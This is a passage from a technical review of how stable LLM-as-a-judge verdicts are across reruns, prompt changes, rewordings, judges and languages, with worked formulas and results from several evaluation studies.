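Only 131 of the 496 items (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs, including six that were ties every time. When Yorke compared single runs, 162 items kept their default outcome. The count is lower across all 17 runs because the reruns gave every item more chances to change, and more runs could lower it further but not raise it.

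Yorke also replaced the judge model in an earlier experiment in May. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the default instructions, produced an aggregate score that differed from GPT-4.1's by only 0.18 points, but it gave a different outcome on 38.3% of items.

### Subtracting the judge's disagreement with itself

The excess change rate is easier to analyse as a formula. Let $d(A,B)$ be the share of items whose outcome differs between a run of prompt $A$ and a run of prompt $B$, and let $d(A,A)$ and $d(B,B)$ be the shares that differ between two runs of the same prompt. The excess is then

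$$d(A,B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[d(A,A) + d(B,B)\big].$$

For label-only output, the reruns disagreed on 21.2% and 5.6% of items, which averages 13.4%. Subtracting that from 41.6% leaves 28.2 points.

The reason for averaging the two becomes clear with a single item. Suppose prompt $A$ gives outcome $k$ (a win, a tie or a loss) with probability $p_k$, and prompt $B$ gives it with probability $q_k$. If the runs are independent, two runs of $A$ disagree with probability $1-\sum p_k^2$, two runs of $B$ with probability $1-\sum q_k^2$, and a run of each with probability $1-\sum p_k q_k$. Putting these into the formula gives

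$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

This is zero if the two prompts give the item the same chance of each outcome, and positive otherwise. An estimate from a few runs can still be slightly below zero by luck.

A team that has rerun only its old prompt can miss the effect of a new one if it subtracts only the old prompt's rerun disagreement from the disagreement between the two prompts. Suppose a judge calls an item a win half the time and a tie half the time under the old prompt, but always a tie under the new one. Two runs of the old prompt disagree 50% of the time, and so do a run of the old and a run of the new, so the subtraction gives zero. Two runs of the new prompt never disagree, so the average rerun rate is 25%, and subtracting that instead gives an excess of 25 points.

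Swapping which of the two prompts is called "old" can reverse the error. If the old prompt is steady and the new one erratic, subtracting the old prompt's reruns leaves all 50 points. The averaged version gives 25 points in both cases.

In Yorke's data, the default had the highest rerun disagreement of all eight setups, so subtracting only that disagreement makes every effect look smaller. The effect of label-only output drops from 28.2 points to 20.5, and that of the accuracy-first criteria from 6.7 to 5.7. The effect of the coding description drops from 3.8 to 2.1, and its interval now includes zero. Subtracting only the label-only setup's disagreement would have put the label-only effect at 36.0 points.

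A prompt that only makes the judge more consistent also produces an excess, because it changes the chances of each outcome even if the most likely outcome stays the same. Yorke reasonably counts this as part of the prompt's effect, so part of the 28.2 points may come from label-only verdicts being more consistent.

The 6.7-point excess could come from a prompt that replaced one perfectly stable outcome with another on 6.7% of items and left the rest alone. It could equally come from a shift of about 26 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another on every item, because $0.26^2$ is about 0.067. The excess therefore isn't a share of items either. Distinguishing these two cases would take many more than two or three runs of each setup.

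The coding description shows why it helps to break the excess down by item type. The excess was 2.2 points (interval −0.4 to 5.0) on the coding items, where the description is true, and 5.5 points (interval 2.5 to 8.8) on the mathematics items, where it is false. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from telling the judge something untrue about the task, although the two intervals overlap.

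### Close calls

Verdicts on some items change much more readily than others, both in reruns and under new prompts. Yorke measured how close each item was by its margin, the distance of its average from zero. A margin of 0 is a tie, and 2 is the strongest possible preference. She took the margins from the default's third run and counted changes between the other two. If she had used the same run for both, items that landed on a tie by chance in that run would have made ties look less stable than they are.

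On a plain rerun, 43.4% of items with a margin of zero changed outcome. The rate was 33.8% at a margin of 0.5, 17.6% at 1, 4.3% at 1.5 and 5.5% at 2. Most of the benchmark's instability therefore comes from items where the judge has little or no preference.

The scoring rule explains part of this. A tie requires an average of exactly zero, so changing one label in one of the two orders usually turns a tie into a win or a loss. Averages of plus or minus 0.5 appeared in 39.0% of the changes between the default and the other setups, compared with a base rate of 29.5%. But when Yorke counted those averages as ties, the default's rerun disagreement fell only from 21.2% to 19.3%, so the scoring rule can't be the main cause.

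*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with Jev, a decision model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. A probability above 0.5 counts as a pass. When Jev judged the same material five times, about 3% of its verdicts on one test set changed at least once, all on cases whose average probability was within 0.1 of the threshold. An LLM judge that returns only a label doesn't show how close a case is to the threshold, so that distance has to be estimated from repeated verdicts or, as in Yorke's study, from a graded scale.

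New prompts change more verdicts on clear cases than reruns do. Across her seven alternative setups, Yorke found an average excess over reruns of about 19 points at a margin of zero, 21 to 24 points at margins of 0.5 and 1, and 8 to 10 points at the two highest margins. Four of the seven setups use label-only output, which had by far the largest effects, so a milder edit would presumably change fewer verdicts on clear cases. But rerunning the old prompt to find items with unstable verdicts would still miss some that a new prompt might change.

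A case that is a close call for the judge may still have a right answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reran 16 judges three to five times per item at temperature zero. They measured self-agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when every rerun gives the same verdict. The coefficient averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, where the reference is human preference, but 0.911 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct but often hard to identify. Some of the strongest judges were exceptions to this pattern, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was equally consistent on both.

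### Why rerun rates differ so widely

Ayyagari found much lower rates than Yorke did, also at temperature zero. He had four judges compare the answers of ten models with a fixed reference answer, and ran every comparison ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent: two runs disagreed on only 0.13% of Arena-Hard comparisons. The highest rate was 9.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of general requests.

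These averages depend on how many items ever receive different verdicts and how often two runs disagree on those items. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. Multiplying these percentages gives the overall disagreement rate of 4.9%. If ten runs split nine to one, 20% of the pairs of runs disagree, and if they split evenly, 56% do, so Gemini's 39.6% is about midway between the two. The disagreement rate on items with changed verdicts was similar for all four judges, at 34% to 40%. The judges differed almost entirely in how many items had changed verdicts at all, which for Haiku was about 19 of 5,000.

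*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a "flip rate" of 13.6%, averaged over 29 items and two small OpenAI judges with 50 runs each. This is the share of runs that differ from the item's most common verdict. If 7 of 50 runs differ from that verdict, the flip rate is 14%, but two runs drawn at random give different verdicts about 24% of the time ($2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86$). Converting the study's published rates to this pairwise measure, item by item, gives at least 18% for each judge, close to Yorke's 21.2%.

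The similarity is partly a coincidence, since those judges ran at temperature 1, where the model picks its words with deliberate randomness. At temperature zero, their flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, or roughly 3–5% and 8–15% disagreement between runs. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) also shows how strongly temperature affects single verdicts. A judge scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures, and the typical spread of an item's five scores grew from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1. The averaged scores ordered the items equally well at all three temperatures, but the items came from three widely separated levels, so even a noisy judge could order them fairly well.

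Temperature can't explain the gap between Yorke and Ayyagari, but several other differences could.

The answers in Yorke's study were unusually well matched. She chose two models whose published head-to-head result was close to 50%, which produces many near-ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* also used closely matched answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Ayyagari's ten models varied in strength and were all compared with an already old version of GPT-4, so more of the comparisons were probably easy.

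Each of Yorke's outcomes also depends on two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. If each verdict changes on 10% of reruns, independently of the other, at least one of them changes on 19%. Not all of these changes alter the outcome, but two verdicts give it more chances to change than one would. Ayyagari used one verdict per comparison, always with the reference answer first. *The Coin Flip Judge?* shuffled the order from run to run, so a judge that prefers whichever answer comes first would look unstable there. In Yorke's design, the same preference would tend to produce a tie on every run.

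With the same judge, items and day, verdicts changed between repeat runs on 17.7% to 21.2% of items in Yorke's four reasoning setups, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% in her four label-only setups. She suggests that the use of reasoning may be the main reason her results differ from Ayyagari's. One possible mechanism, which Ayyagari mentions, is that tiny numerical differences in the computation can build up over more steps when the judge writes a long text before its verdict.

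However, reasoning alone can't be enough to make a judge unstable. Ayyagari's judges also had to give an explanation before a verdict, and Haiku still almost never changed its verdict. The instability in Yorke's study also doesn't come mainly from asking the judge to write its own answer first, because the accuracy-first setup skips that step and had almost the same rerun disagreement as the default.

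Ayyagari treats his rates as lower bounds because he left caching on, so the provider may have returned stored replies to repeated requests instead of generating new verdicts. Norman and colleagues bypassed the cache and still found little instability, as their high coefficients show. But in a small check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a judge called Luna changed 11 of 82 verdicts (13.4%) when it repeated them with the cache bypassed.

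No study has varied all these factors one at a time, so there is no general rerun rate to use. Even within Yorke's experiment, the rate ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on the prompt.

### Changed verdicts and wrong verdicts

Yorke had no answer key, so her churn can't be split into recoveries and regressions. The 134 or so items that changed under the accuracy-first criteria might have mostly improved or mostly got worse. The figures also don't show whether a steady verdict is right, even for the 131 items that never changed.

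Yorke could check the answers to only four items. One was a programming problem with three worked examples, on which the candidate's code failed all three and the baseline's passed all three. In the May experiment, the judge gave the candidate a decisive win under the default setup. Under the accuracy-first criteria, it preferred the working code. But when Yorke reran the default setup unchanged in August, the judge preferred the working code then too, so someone comparing single runs could have credited the new criteria with a correction that also occurred without them. On the other three items, both answers passed her checks, but the judge still named winners, and these changed from setup to setup.

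A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate. In the clearest example, Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a self-agreement coefficient of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of any judge they reran. It also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges in their wider comparison, with the share of verdicts for the first answer 19 percentage points from an even split, and it was among the weakest judges on JudgeBench.

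The size of the churn may not carry over to other tests either. Comparing two models of very different ability would leave fewer close calls and probably produce less churn. Yorke's results also come from one benchmark, one main judge and reruns on a single day. Each alternative setup changes several instructions at once, so the excess of 28.2 points can only be attributed to the label-only package as a whole. Under Arena-Hard's criteria, that package also removes the instruction to check the answers for mistakes.

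### Which uses survive

Comparing two systems by their aggregate score mostly gives the same result despite these changed verdicts. In all nine runs of Yorke's reasoning setups, the candidate scored between 52.6 and 54.5, whichever criteria the judge used. But with label-only output, it scored between 49.3 and 50.0 in all eight runs, which turned a narrow lead into a near draw. A team comparing evenly matched models could therefore reach a different conclusion after changing the output format.

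A model's rank on a crowded leaderboard is less stable. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in three unchanged runs of the default when scored against 27 other models by Arena-Hard's own method. In Ayyagari's ten-model leaderboards, the top model never changed on a rerun, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five also stayed the same every time. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, more than half of the pairs of runs on Arena-Hard had different models in the top three.

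More reruns would not settle most of the close rankings. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking. When he simulated a judge with no rerun noise, the number was still six, because 500 requests are too few to separate models of such similar strength. More requests would help with the ranking but would not make individual verdicts more stable.

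Changed verdicts are a much bigger problem for uses that depend on single verdicts. An item-by-item comparison of the first two runs of Yorke's default would show 56 apparent gains and 49 apparent losses for the candidate, although neither the answers nor the instructions had changed. A developer testing a new version of a model would get the same kind of noise in a list of newly failing items, and couldn't tell which failures were real by inspecting the list.

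For training data, the harm depends on how the pipeline handles ties. Most changed verdicts in Yorke's study moved into or out of a tie. Only 2.0% of items switched between a win and a loss when the default was rerun, rising to 5.1% with the accuracy-first criteria. A pipeline that discards ties would therefore mostly gain or lose training pairs, with a small share entering the data with the preferred answer reversed. If a pipeline has to pick a winner every time, every changed verdict reverses the preferred answer.

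Safety review also relies on single verdicts, and the contested cases may matter most. Yorke lists safety review among the uses at risk but didn't test it. Her judge compared pairs of answers, while a safety grader usually decides whether one answer breaks a rule, so researchers would need to measure separately how often a safety grader's verdicts change between reruns.

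## Why one prompt change helps some cases and harms others

Chance can make recoveries and regressions nearly cancel, but it doesn't explain why a new prompt changes particular verdicts in opposite directions. The prompt may change how strict the judge is, or which qualities it rewards. Its effect may also depend on the judge model and the language of the text. Verdicts sometimes change even when the new instructions mean the same as the old ones. These causes need different fixes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

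### A stricter or more lenient pass mark

Suppose a judge gives each answer a latent (unseen) score and passes those that score above a pass mark. The test set has 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. Scores are normally distributed in both groups with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones. A new prompt raises the pass mark from −0.5 to 0.5 and changes nothing else.

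| Pass mark | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Accuracy | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93 | 31 | 81% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 69 | 7 | 81% | 38% |

The judge now fails about 48 answers that it used to pass. This corrects the verdict on about 24 bad answers and introduces an error on about 24 good ones, so accuracy stays at 81%. These answers scored between the two marks, so many are close calls.

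Accuracy held steady because equal numbers of good and bad answers lay between the marks. With 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, the same change would make the judge fail about 44 more good answers and catch only 5 more bad ones, so accuracy would fall from 91% to 72%. A balanced test set can therefore hide a shift that would greatly reduce accuracy in use, where most answers may be good. Automatic searches for better prompts can miss the same shift if they compare prompts by accuracy alone.

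*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) shows that wording can move a judge's threshold. Judges received a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and had to decide whether the agent had behaved safely. The strict and lenient policies covered the same risks, but the strict one counted any violation, while the lenient one counted only clear and significant violations. Five judges were tested on 200 records each, and switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". The test measures only the direction of the changes, so it doesn't show whether each judge moved by the right amount.

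A prompt can also make a judge stricter as a side effect, though the evidence here that the threshold moved is less direct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models check Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Each judge was given the correct answer. The base prompt gave a minimal instruction, a short prompt added detail and four examples, and a long prompt added principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Each model used every prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 setups.

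Accuracy was 96.6% with the base prompt, 96.8% with the short one and 96.0% with the long one. But the share of the judge's errors that were wrong passes fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the long one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call this share "leniency", which is narrower than the word's usual meaning of how readily a judge passes answers. In the worked example, this share would fall from 82% to 18%.

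A share of errors can fall because there are fewer wrong passes or because there are more wrong fails. Multiplying the published error totals by the leniency rates separates the two:

| Judge | Prompt | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Base | 330 | 76 | 96.6% |
| All ten | Long | 249 | 226 | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss 120b | Base | 16 | 9 | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss 120b | Long | 4 | 25 | 97.6% |
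| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Base | 19 | 4 | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Long | 22 | 54 | 93.7% |

The results for gpt-oss look much like the worked example, with 12 fewer wrong passes, 16 more wrong fails and almost the same accuracy. DeepSeek also became stricter with the long prompt, but it made 50 more wrong fails and no fewer wrong passes. Across all ten models, wrong fails roughly tripled while wrong passes dropped by about a quarter.

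When the long prompt replaced the base prompt, 2.5% of verdicts changed from "correct" to "incorrect" and 0.6% changed the other way. Some of these changes are probably noise, because changing only the reasoning effort altered 2.0% of verdicts without a measurable effect on accuracy or leniency. But noise wouldn't cause about four times as many changes in one direction as in the other, so the long prompt almost certainly made the judges stricter.

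It's less certain that the long prompt did so by moving a threshold, because it also tells the judge to check the reasoning behind an answer and to fail the whole response for one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. A response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning would pass under the base prompt but could fail under the long one because the criterion is different, not because the threshold moved. The answer key adds some doubt too, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' own majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the setups agreed, and settled only the remaining 47 items by hand.

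The rating scale can also shift verdicts. In a second experiment, the same ten models rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the results with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. They varied the amount of detail in the prompt, used scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and converted all ratings to the seven-point scale. For one combination of model and prompt, changing only the scale shifted the average toxicity bias by 0.93 points.

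That figure is the maximum, and it depends on the −3 to 3 scale. Without that scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points and the average was 0.07. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treat zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. If so, a harmless sentence might get a score near 0 instead of −3, while a hateful one would still get a 3. A correction that treated low and high scores differently could fix that, but subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't.

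In search evaluation, changing the prompt can alter many individual verdicts but barely affect the ranking of search systems. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) used a collection of search topics for which human assessors had already marked documents as relevant or not. They kept 256 human verdicts per topic and had five language models judge the rest under two published prompts. Then they ranked the search systems using the combined verdicts.

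With Ministral-3 as the judge, the system rankings correlated with the all-human rankings at 0.85 under one prompt and 0.84 under the other, on a standard measure of the top 50 results. The judge's agreement with the assessors' verdicts was 0.49 under the first prompt but 0.33 under the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that the prompt changes the judge's threshold for relevance. A judge that accepts more documents from every system would raise all the systems' scores without changing their order.

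The threshold shift in this study is a plausible inference, but stable rankings are weak evidence for it, because random errors spread evenly over the systems would also leave their order mostly intact. Marking every unjudged document as irrelevant gave worse than chance agreement with the assessors (−0.34), yet it still produced a ranking correlation of 0.70 on one measure.

### A different order of merit

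A new prompt can also change which answers the judge scores higher. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. One answer is friendly and full of travel tips but gives Sydney as the capital. The other is just "Canberra." On a five-point scale, the first deserves a 5 for helpful tone and detail and a 1 for accuracy, while the second deserves a 2 for tone and detail and a 5 for accuracy. Changing the prompt to put more weight on accuracy can therefore reverse which answer scores higher.

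A judge that gives tone and detail 80% of the weight scores the answers 4.2 and 2.6. If a new prompt keeps the same criteria but raises the weight of accuracy to 70%, the scores become 2.2 and 4.1, which reverses the order.

Recalibration can't undo this. To recalibrate a judge is to convert its new scores to the old scale, for example by adding a point to each or by lowering the pass mark. Any sensible conversion keeps a higher score higher. If a prompt only moved the pass mark from −0.5 to 0.5, and the judge reports its scores, moving the mark back restores every verdict. But no conversion of 2.2 and 4.1 will put the Sydney answer back on top. (A judge that returns only "pass" or "fail" can't be recalibrated in this way even after a simple threshold shift, because there are no scores to convert.)

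The pass rate also stops being a useful warning that verdicts have changed. Suppose the pass mark stays at 0 for the same 200 answers. The new prompt gives good and bad answers the same score distributions as before, but reshuffles the answers within each group, so that old and new scores correlate at 0.8. Accuracy stays at 84% and the pass rate at 50%, but about 24 verdicts change, with 12 recoveries and 12 regressions. Changing the pass mark would not restore the old verdicts.

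The distinction between stricter scoring and a changed ranking matters even more for pairwise comparisons, because only a changed ranking can reverse a preference in training data. A judge that becomes stricter by the same amount for both answers still prefers the same one.

No study here isolates the effect, though Yorke's test of accuracy-first criteria comes close. Those criteria produced more direct switches between a win and a loss than a rerun did, and a change only in how readily the judge calls ties wouldn't cause such switches. But the test also dropped the instruction for the judge to write its own answer first, which may explain part of the increase.

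In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026), LLM judges rated summaries on criteria such as conciseness and coverage of the main ideas, then gave an overall score. With plain instructions, the average score for main ideas was between 3.5 and 3.8 out of 5, depending on how much text is available in the language. With chain-of-thought instructions, it fell to about 3.0, yet the average overall score was the highest of any strategy tested on summaries. The overall score must therefore have become less dependent on main ideas, or scores on other criteria must have risen enough to compensate. Either change would tend to affect which summaries rank highest, but the averages don't show whether any two summaries changed places.

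### Effects that depend on the judge and the language

A prompt that helps one judge can harm another. Gienapp and colleagues tested two prompts against human verdicts. The prompt that lowered Ministral-3's agreement with the assessors from 0.49 to 0.33 raised GPT-4o's from 0.40 to 0.54. It also improved GPT-4o's system rankings, from a correlation of 0.73 to 0.83 on the top ten results, so rankings aren't always as stable as they were for Ministral-3.

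Adding examples had equally mixed effects. Gienapp and colleagues gave the judges four relevant and four irrelevant documents as examples for each topic. Whether the examples helped even a single judge, Ministral-3, depended on the instructions around them. Its agreement fell from 0.49 to 0.32 under one prompt and rose from 0.33 to 0.47 under the other.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested this kind of dependence on a much larger scale. They compared nine prompting strategies across four open-weight judges and 27 languages, on translation, summarisation, question answering and mathematics. The strategies included chain of thought, giving the judge a professional role, and translating the instructions into the language of the text. The judges gave more than a million overall scores from 1 to 5.

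The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in these scores and the choice of strategy for 1.2%. The interaction between the two accounted for 5.6%, so the choice of strategy mattered far more for a given judge than the strategies' average effects suggest.

Translating the instructions produces the clearest reversal. The table gives the change in average score from plain English instructions for five of the 19 languages compared.

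| Language | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Hausa | −1.56 | +1.19 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Igbo | +0.02 | +0.48 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| All 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Translating the instructions lowers Aya's scores for Yoruba by more than two points on a five-point scale. But the four averages in the bottom row have a mean of about +0.05, so someone who averaged over judges would conclude that translation does almost nothing.

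Aya's average is also misleading. Its drop of 0.32 comes entirely from Yoruba, Hausa, Swahili and Persian, where scores fell by 1.2 to 2.2 points. Over the other 15 languages, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly. A test in only a few of those other languages would have missed the large drops.

A developer can't predict which languages a prompt change will affect from the amount of available training text alone. Mehrabi and colleagues warn that aggregate scores hide losses in low-resource languages, those with little training text, and Yoruba is one example. But Aya's scores for Igbo and Kinyarwanda, which are also low-resource, hardly changed, while its scores for Persian, which the study classes as mid-resource, fell sharply.

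Poor translation of the instructions might explain some of the losses, since native speakers checked them in only some languages. But it's unlikely to explain all of the losses, because the Persian instructions were among those checked, and Aya had a large drop with the same Yoruba instructions as Gemma, which had a rise.

Gemma's gain of +0.83 is harder to interpret. With plain instructions, it gave far lower scores than the other judges (an average of 2.29 in question answering, for example), but its scores under the other strategies were in the normal range. Much of the gain may therefore reflect a poor baseline that almost any other strategy would have improved on. The same baseline probably explains part of the measured interaction between judge and strategy.

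Most of the texts were also human-written references, chosen because their quality should be high. A lower score for such a text is probably a mistake, but a higher score could mean only that the judge has become more lenient. To check accuracy, Mehrabi and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of machine translations into African languages. For Gemma, translated instructions gave the highest correlation with human ratings of any strategy, 0.46. For Aya, they gave the lowest, 0.22, compared with 0.40 when Aya was given a professional role. So the reversal also appears in the judges' agreement with human ratings, at least for translation.

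The evidence that effects reverse between judges is weaker for chain-of-thought and role prompts. Mehrabi and colleagues make this claim about prompting strategies in general, based partly on ranking the strategies by average score for each judge. The average correlation between two judges' rankings was 0.46 for translation in high-resource languages, 0.04 in low-resource ones, and between −0.30 and 0.10 for summaries. But many scores were close to the maximum, where tiny differences can reorder the strategies. For all four judges, role prompts did better against the human ratings than English instructions with a note about the text's language, so role prompts may transfer between judges better than the general claim suggests.

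### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Weng and colleagues also tested changes to the safety policy that should make no difference. They altered the sentence structure, replaced words with equivalents, or moved exceptions from the middle of the policy to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved six aspects of the policy's meaning, including scope, exceptions and burden of proof. The annotators accepted 97% of the rewrites at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the others until every rewrite passed.

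Each judge evaluated every item three times under the original policy, at temperature zero, and once under each rewrite. The excess figures below show how far, in percentage points, the changes exceed the judge's disagreement across reruns.

| Judge | Rerun disagreement | Sentence structure | Vocabulary | Exceptions moved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
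| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The combined excess was statistically significant for Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, so wording can change these judges' verdicts even when careful readers find no change in meaning. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Haiku and DeepSeek. A plausible reason is that an exception stands out more at the front of the policy, but the study measured only the verdicts.

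GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five, had no measurable excess. That is encouraging, but the correction for noise may be too strong for judges with high rerun disagreement. Weng and colleagues appear to compare each rewrite with the majority verdict of the three original runs, but they measure noise by comparing single runs with each other. Comparing single runs gives a higher figure, as it did for the flip rates in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Subtracting this higher figure could hide a small effect of wording and would help explain the negative values.

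Close calls don't account for all the changes. In one of the two main test sets, half of the items were clear cases, meaning that a strict and a lenient human standard led to the same verdict. On these alone, the four smaller judges still had an excess of 2.7 to 6.5 points. Some of these cases may still have been close calls for the judge, even though they were clear to people.

The judges mostly changed their verdicts on different items. For each pair of judges, Weng and colleagues divided the number of items on which both changed their verdict by the number on which at least one did. The result was below 0.20 for every pair and below 0.05 for two pairs. They conclude that the instability comes from the models and not from the content of the items.

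Chance would also produce low overlap. If two judges each changed their verdicts on a random quarter of the items, the expected overlap would be about 0.14, and for a random tenth it would be about 0.05. Each rewrite ran only once, so some of the changes are rerun noise, which lowers the overlap further. The figures are good evidence that knowing which items one judge changed does little to predict which items another changed. This fits Hardy and Kim's finding that the models shared almost no prompt effects on particular lessons. Showing that each judge has its own stable weak spots would require repeated runs of the same rewrites.

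A judge's sensitivity to rewording also depends on the policy. Under a second policy with a different structure, the combined excess ranged from 0.5 to 6.1 points. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess of the four smaller judges under the first policy but the largest under the second.

### Do human raters react to new instructions too?

If people also change their answers when the instructions change, some of the changes in LLM judges' verdicts may be reasonable responses to a different question. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested this in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* by giving people and models the same changes in instructions. Five models labelled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony or emotion, answering 100 times for each combination of text and prompt. People did the offensiveness and emotion tasks on a smaller set of texts, with ten prompts per task and ten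 raters for each combination of text and prompt.

Both people and models responded to changes in the available labels or their format. This is unsurprising, since some answers have to change when the labels become finer. Typing errors and a reversed label order affected the models' answers more than the people's. These edits do not change the task, so the models' extra sensitivity to them is harder to justify.

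The study compares distributions of answers, so it doesn't show how many individual verdicts improved or got worse. Li and colleagues also chose six of the ten prompts tested on people according to whether they had caused large, medium or small changes in the models' answers, so the set is unsuitable for estimating how much people react to a typical edit.

We still don't know whether people would also change their verdicts after a rewording like those in the safety study. Weng and colleagues' annotators compared the meaning of the policies but didn't use both versions to judge the agents' behaviour. A study could test this directly by giving one group of raters the original policy and another group the version with relocated exceptions.

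## How large prompt effects usually are and how many prompts reveal the extremes

Rewording a judge prompt without changing the task usually changes few verdicts. When the judge chooses between two answers, rewording changes an average of 3 to 6 verdicts in every hundred, beyond those that rerunning the same prompt would change. When the judge uses a five-point scale, the average is about 18. These averages come from five wordings per task, which is too few to show whether one wording in twenty changes far more verdicts.

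### Five wordings for each of four tasks

The averages are from *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of 880 items. Judges check 250 statements for accuracy, rate the coherence of 250 texts, pick the more relevant of two passages in 250 items, and pick the better of two answers in 130. Each task has five short instruction templates. For factuality, one template is "Is this statement factually correct?" and another is "Fact-check the statement below." All five use the same set of possible answers.

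Every item goes to the judge under two of the five templates. The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items that get the same verdict both times:

$$\mathrm{JSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,j(p_i) = j(p'_i)\,\big],$$

where $j(p_i)$ and $j(p'_i)$ are the judge's verdicts on item $i$ under the two wordings. Subtracting the judge's agreement with itself on reruns gives the excess change rate with its sign reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence rating to 79.2% of texts when the wording changed and to 99.8% when it didn't, so its excess is 20.6 points.

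The table gives the excess in percentage points. The medians are calculated from the published results for each judge.

| Task | Verdict | Judges | Mean excess | Median excess | Lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 | 16.2 | 6.2 to 33.2 |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.2 to 14.0 |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 0.0 to 13.1 |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 3.4 | 2.9 | −0.8 to 11.4 |

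Judges differ most on coherence, where Llama 3.1 8B's excess is 27 points higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash's. On all four tasks the mean is above the median, because a few judges are much more sensitive than the rest. On relevance, the highest figure is about four times the median. We can't infer from this lopsided distribution over judges whether the distribution over prompts is lopsided too.

Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from the rating scale. When JudgeSense counts ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the average excess on coherence falls from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changed ratings moved by a single point. A team that only needs to know whether a text passes will therefore see fewer changes than a team that uses the full scale, although a yes-or-no verdict can stay the same while the judge's confidence falls.

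The judge counts in the table vary because JudgeSense leaves out any judge-task pair in which the judge agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats. A very noisy judge can look insensitive to wording. Suppose a new wording lowers the chance of a "yes" from 100% to 60%. The excess is 0.4², or 16 points. If the judge was already inconsistent and the chance falls from 60% to 40%, the excess is only 4 points. This happened when JudgeSense ran Haiku through an agent harness, software that passes the items to the model in batches of fifty. The excess on coherence fell from 20.6 points to 12.4, which on its own would suggest that the harness made the judge more stable, but the share of ratings that differed between wordings rose from 20.8% to 44.0%.

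Many of the individual results are too imprecise to use. For each combination of judge and task, JudgeSense calculates the smallest effect that the test would have detected 80% of the time. In 36 of the 87 remaining combinations, the measured effect was smaller than that. These included 13 of the 24 combinations on relevance and none on coherence. A judge with a small excess on relevance may be stable, or the test may have been too small to detect its instability.

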